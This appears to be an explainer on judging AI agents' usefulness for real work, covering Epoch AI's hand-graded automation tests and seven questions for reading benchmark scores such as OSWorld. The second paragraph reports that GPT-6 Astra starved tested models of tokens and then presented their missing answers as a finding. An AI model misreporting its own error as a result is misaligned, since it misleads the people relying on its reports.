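Epoch AI has tested models on work that its staff need to get done. The series began in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a plan to choose tasks people do regularly, judge the results subjectively and repeat the test as models improve. The models failed all three tasks. One, according to gu-log's *An Epoch AI Researcher Tested It* (2026), was to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack in a browser, which is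 clearly a computer-use task.

Epoch later expanded the test and began grading the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. They stress that this is still a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every result. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models.

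*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. So two models with similar benchmark results can differ a lot in how much correction their work needs, at least at one organization.

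These averages are only indirect evidence about computer use. The tasks include graphic design, planning research, running a pilot experiment and analyzing a data center. They require models to gather context and use tools, but an agent can do much of this work with code and files. Hong and colleagues give no separate result for work done through a graphical interface, so Ho's browser task is a much clearer test of whether an agent can use one.

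Hong and colleagues acknowledge that these hand-graded tests take more work than most standard benchmarks. Outsiders can't easily repeat them, because the standard depends partly on what Epoch's staff would accept. Another employer might be stricter about charts and more lenient about research plans.

Scores are also hard to compare over time because dropping solved tasks lowers the average. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. This was sensible, since Epoch now partly automates that step, but it affects the score. A model that scores 100% on one of six equally weighted tasks and 65% on each of the other five averages 71%, but only 65% after evaluators drop the solved task.

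### Seven questions to ask of a published score

Small tests on real work help show whether a benchmark's ranking holds up, but most scores a reader sees will still come from fixed benchmarks. Seven questions help in interpreting those scores. Most of the examples come from the official OSWorld-Verified workbook.

| Question | How much the answer can matter |
|---|---|
| Which version, and which tasks? | OSWorld entries may cover 361 or 369 tasks, and most instructions changed in July 2025. |
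| Is the score binary or partial? | On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol has a binary score of 27.34% and a partial score of 62.72%. |
| Which scaffold? | OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself and 56.0% inside a framework called Agent S2.5. |
| What was the step limit? | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. |
| How many runs, and did the agent get several attempts? | GPT-5 in Agent S3 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task and scored 69.9% with ten to choose from. |
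| Which tools could the agent use? | The entry with 90.2% had a channel for code, and the one with 86.0% did not. |
| Who or what graded the runs? | On one set of phone tasks, UI-TARS passed 21.9% according to a language model and 16.9% according to programs. |

A score gain often has more than one possible cause. Pointer Agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 72.1% to 81.5%, but it changed the scaffold and added a channel for code, so we can't tell from the scores alone which change helped. Epoch's *OSWORLD 2.0* page makes such comparisons easier by listing each run's reasoning setting, tools, step limit and estimated cost alongside its results.

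The OSWorld-Verified workbook lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for results from a single run, although nobody measured their variation. Holo3, with two runs, has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The top agent leads Fable 5 by 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks, based on one run each.

An average over several runs can also hide whether an agent is dependable. Suppose one agent always solves the same 80% of tasks, while another has an independent 80% chance on every task in every run. Both average 80%, but over four runs the first solves 80% of the tasks all four times, and the second solves only about 41% of them all four times. A user with a weekly report to file would much rather have the first, because they would soon learn which jobs to give it.

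Mercor (2026) reports how consistently models solve tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1, its benchmark of professional work. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent model and solved 56.3% of the tasks in all four runs, although some comparable models solved more tasks at least once.

OpenAI's recent announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The sentence with these figures doesn't specify whether they are binary or partial scores. It's fairly clear that they are partial, because 65.7% is close to Sol's partial score on the public leaderboard and more than twice its binary score.

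If GPT-6 Astra earned about as much credit on its unfinished tasks as Sol did, it finished about 47% of all the tasks.
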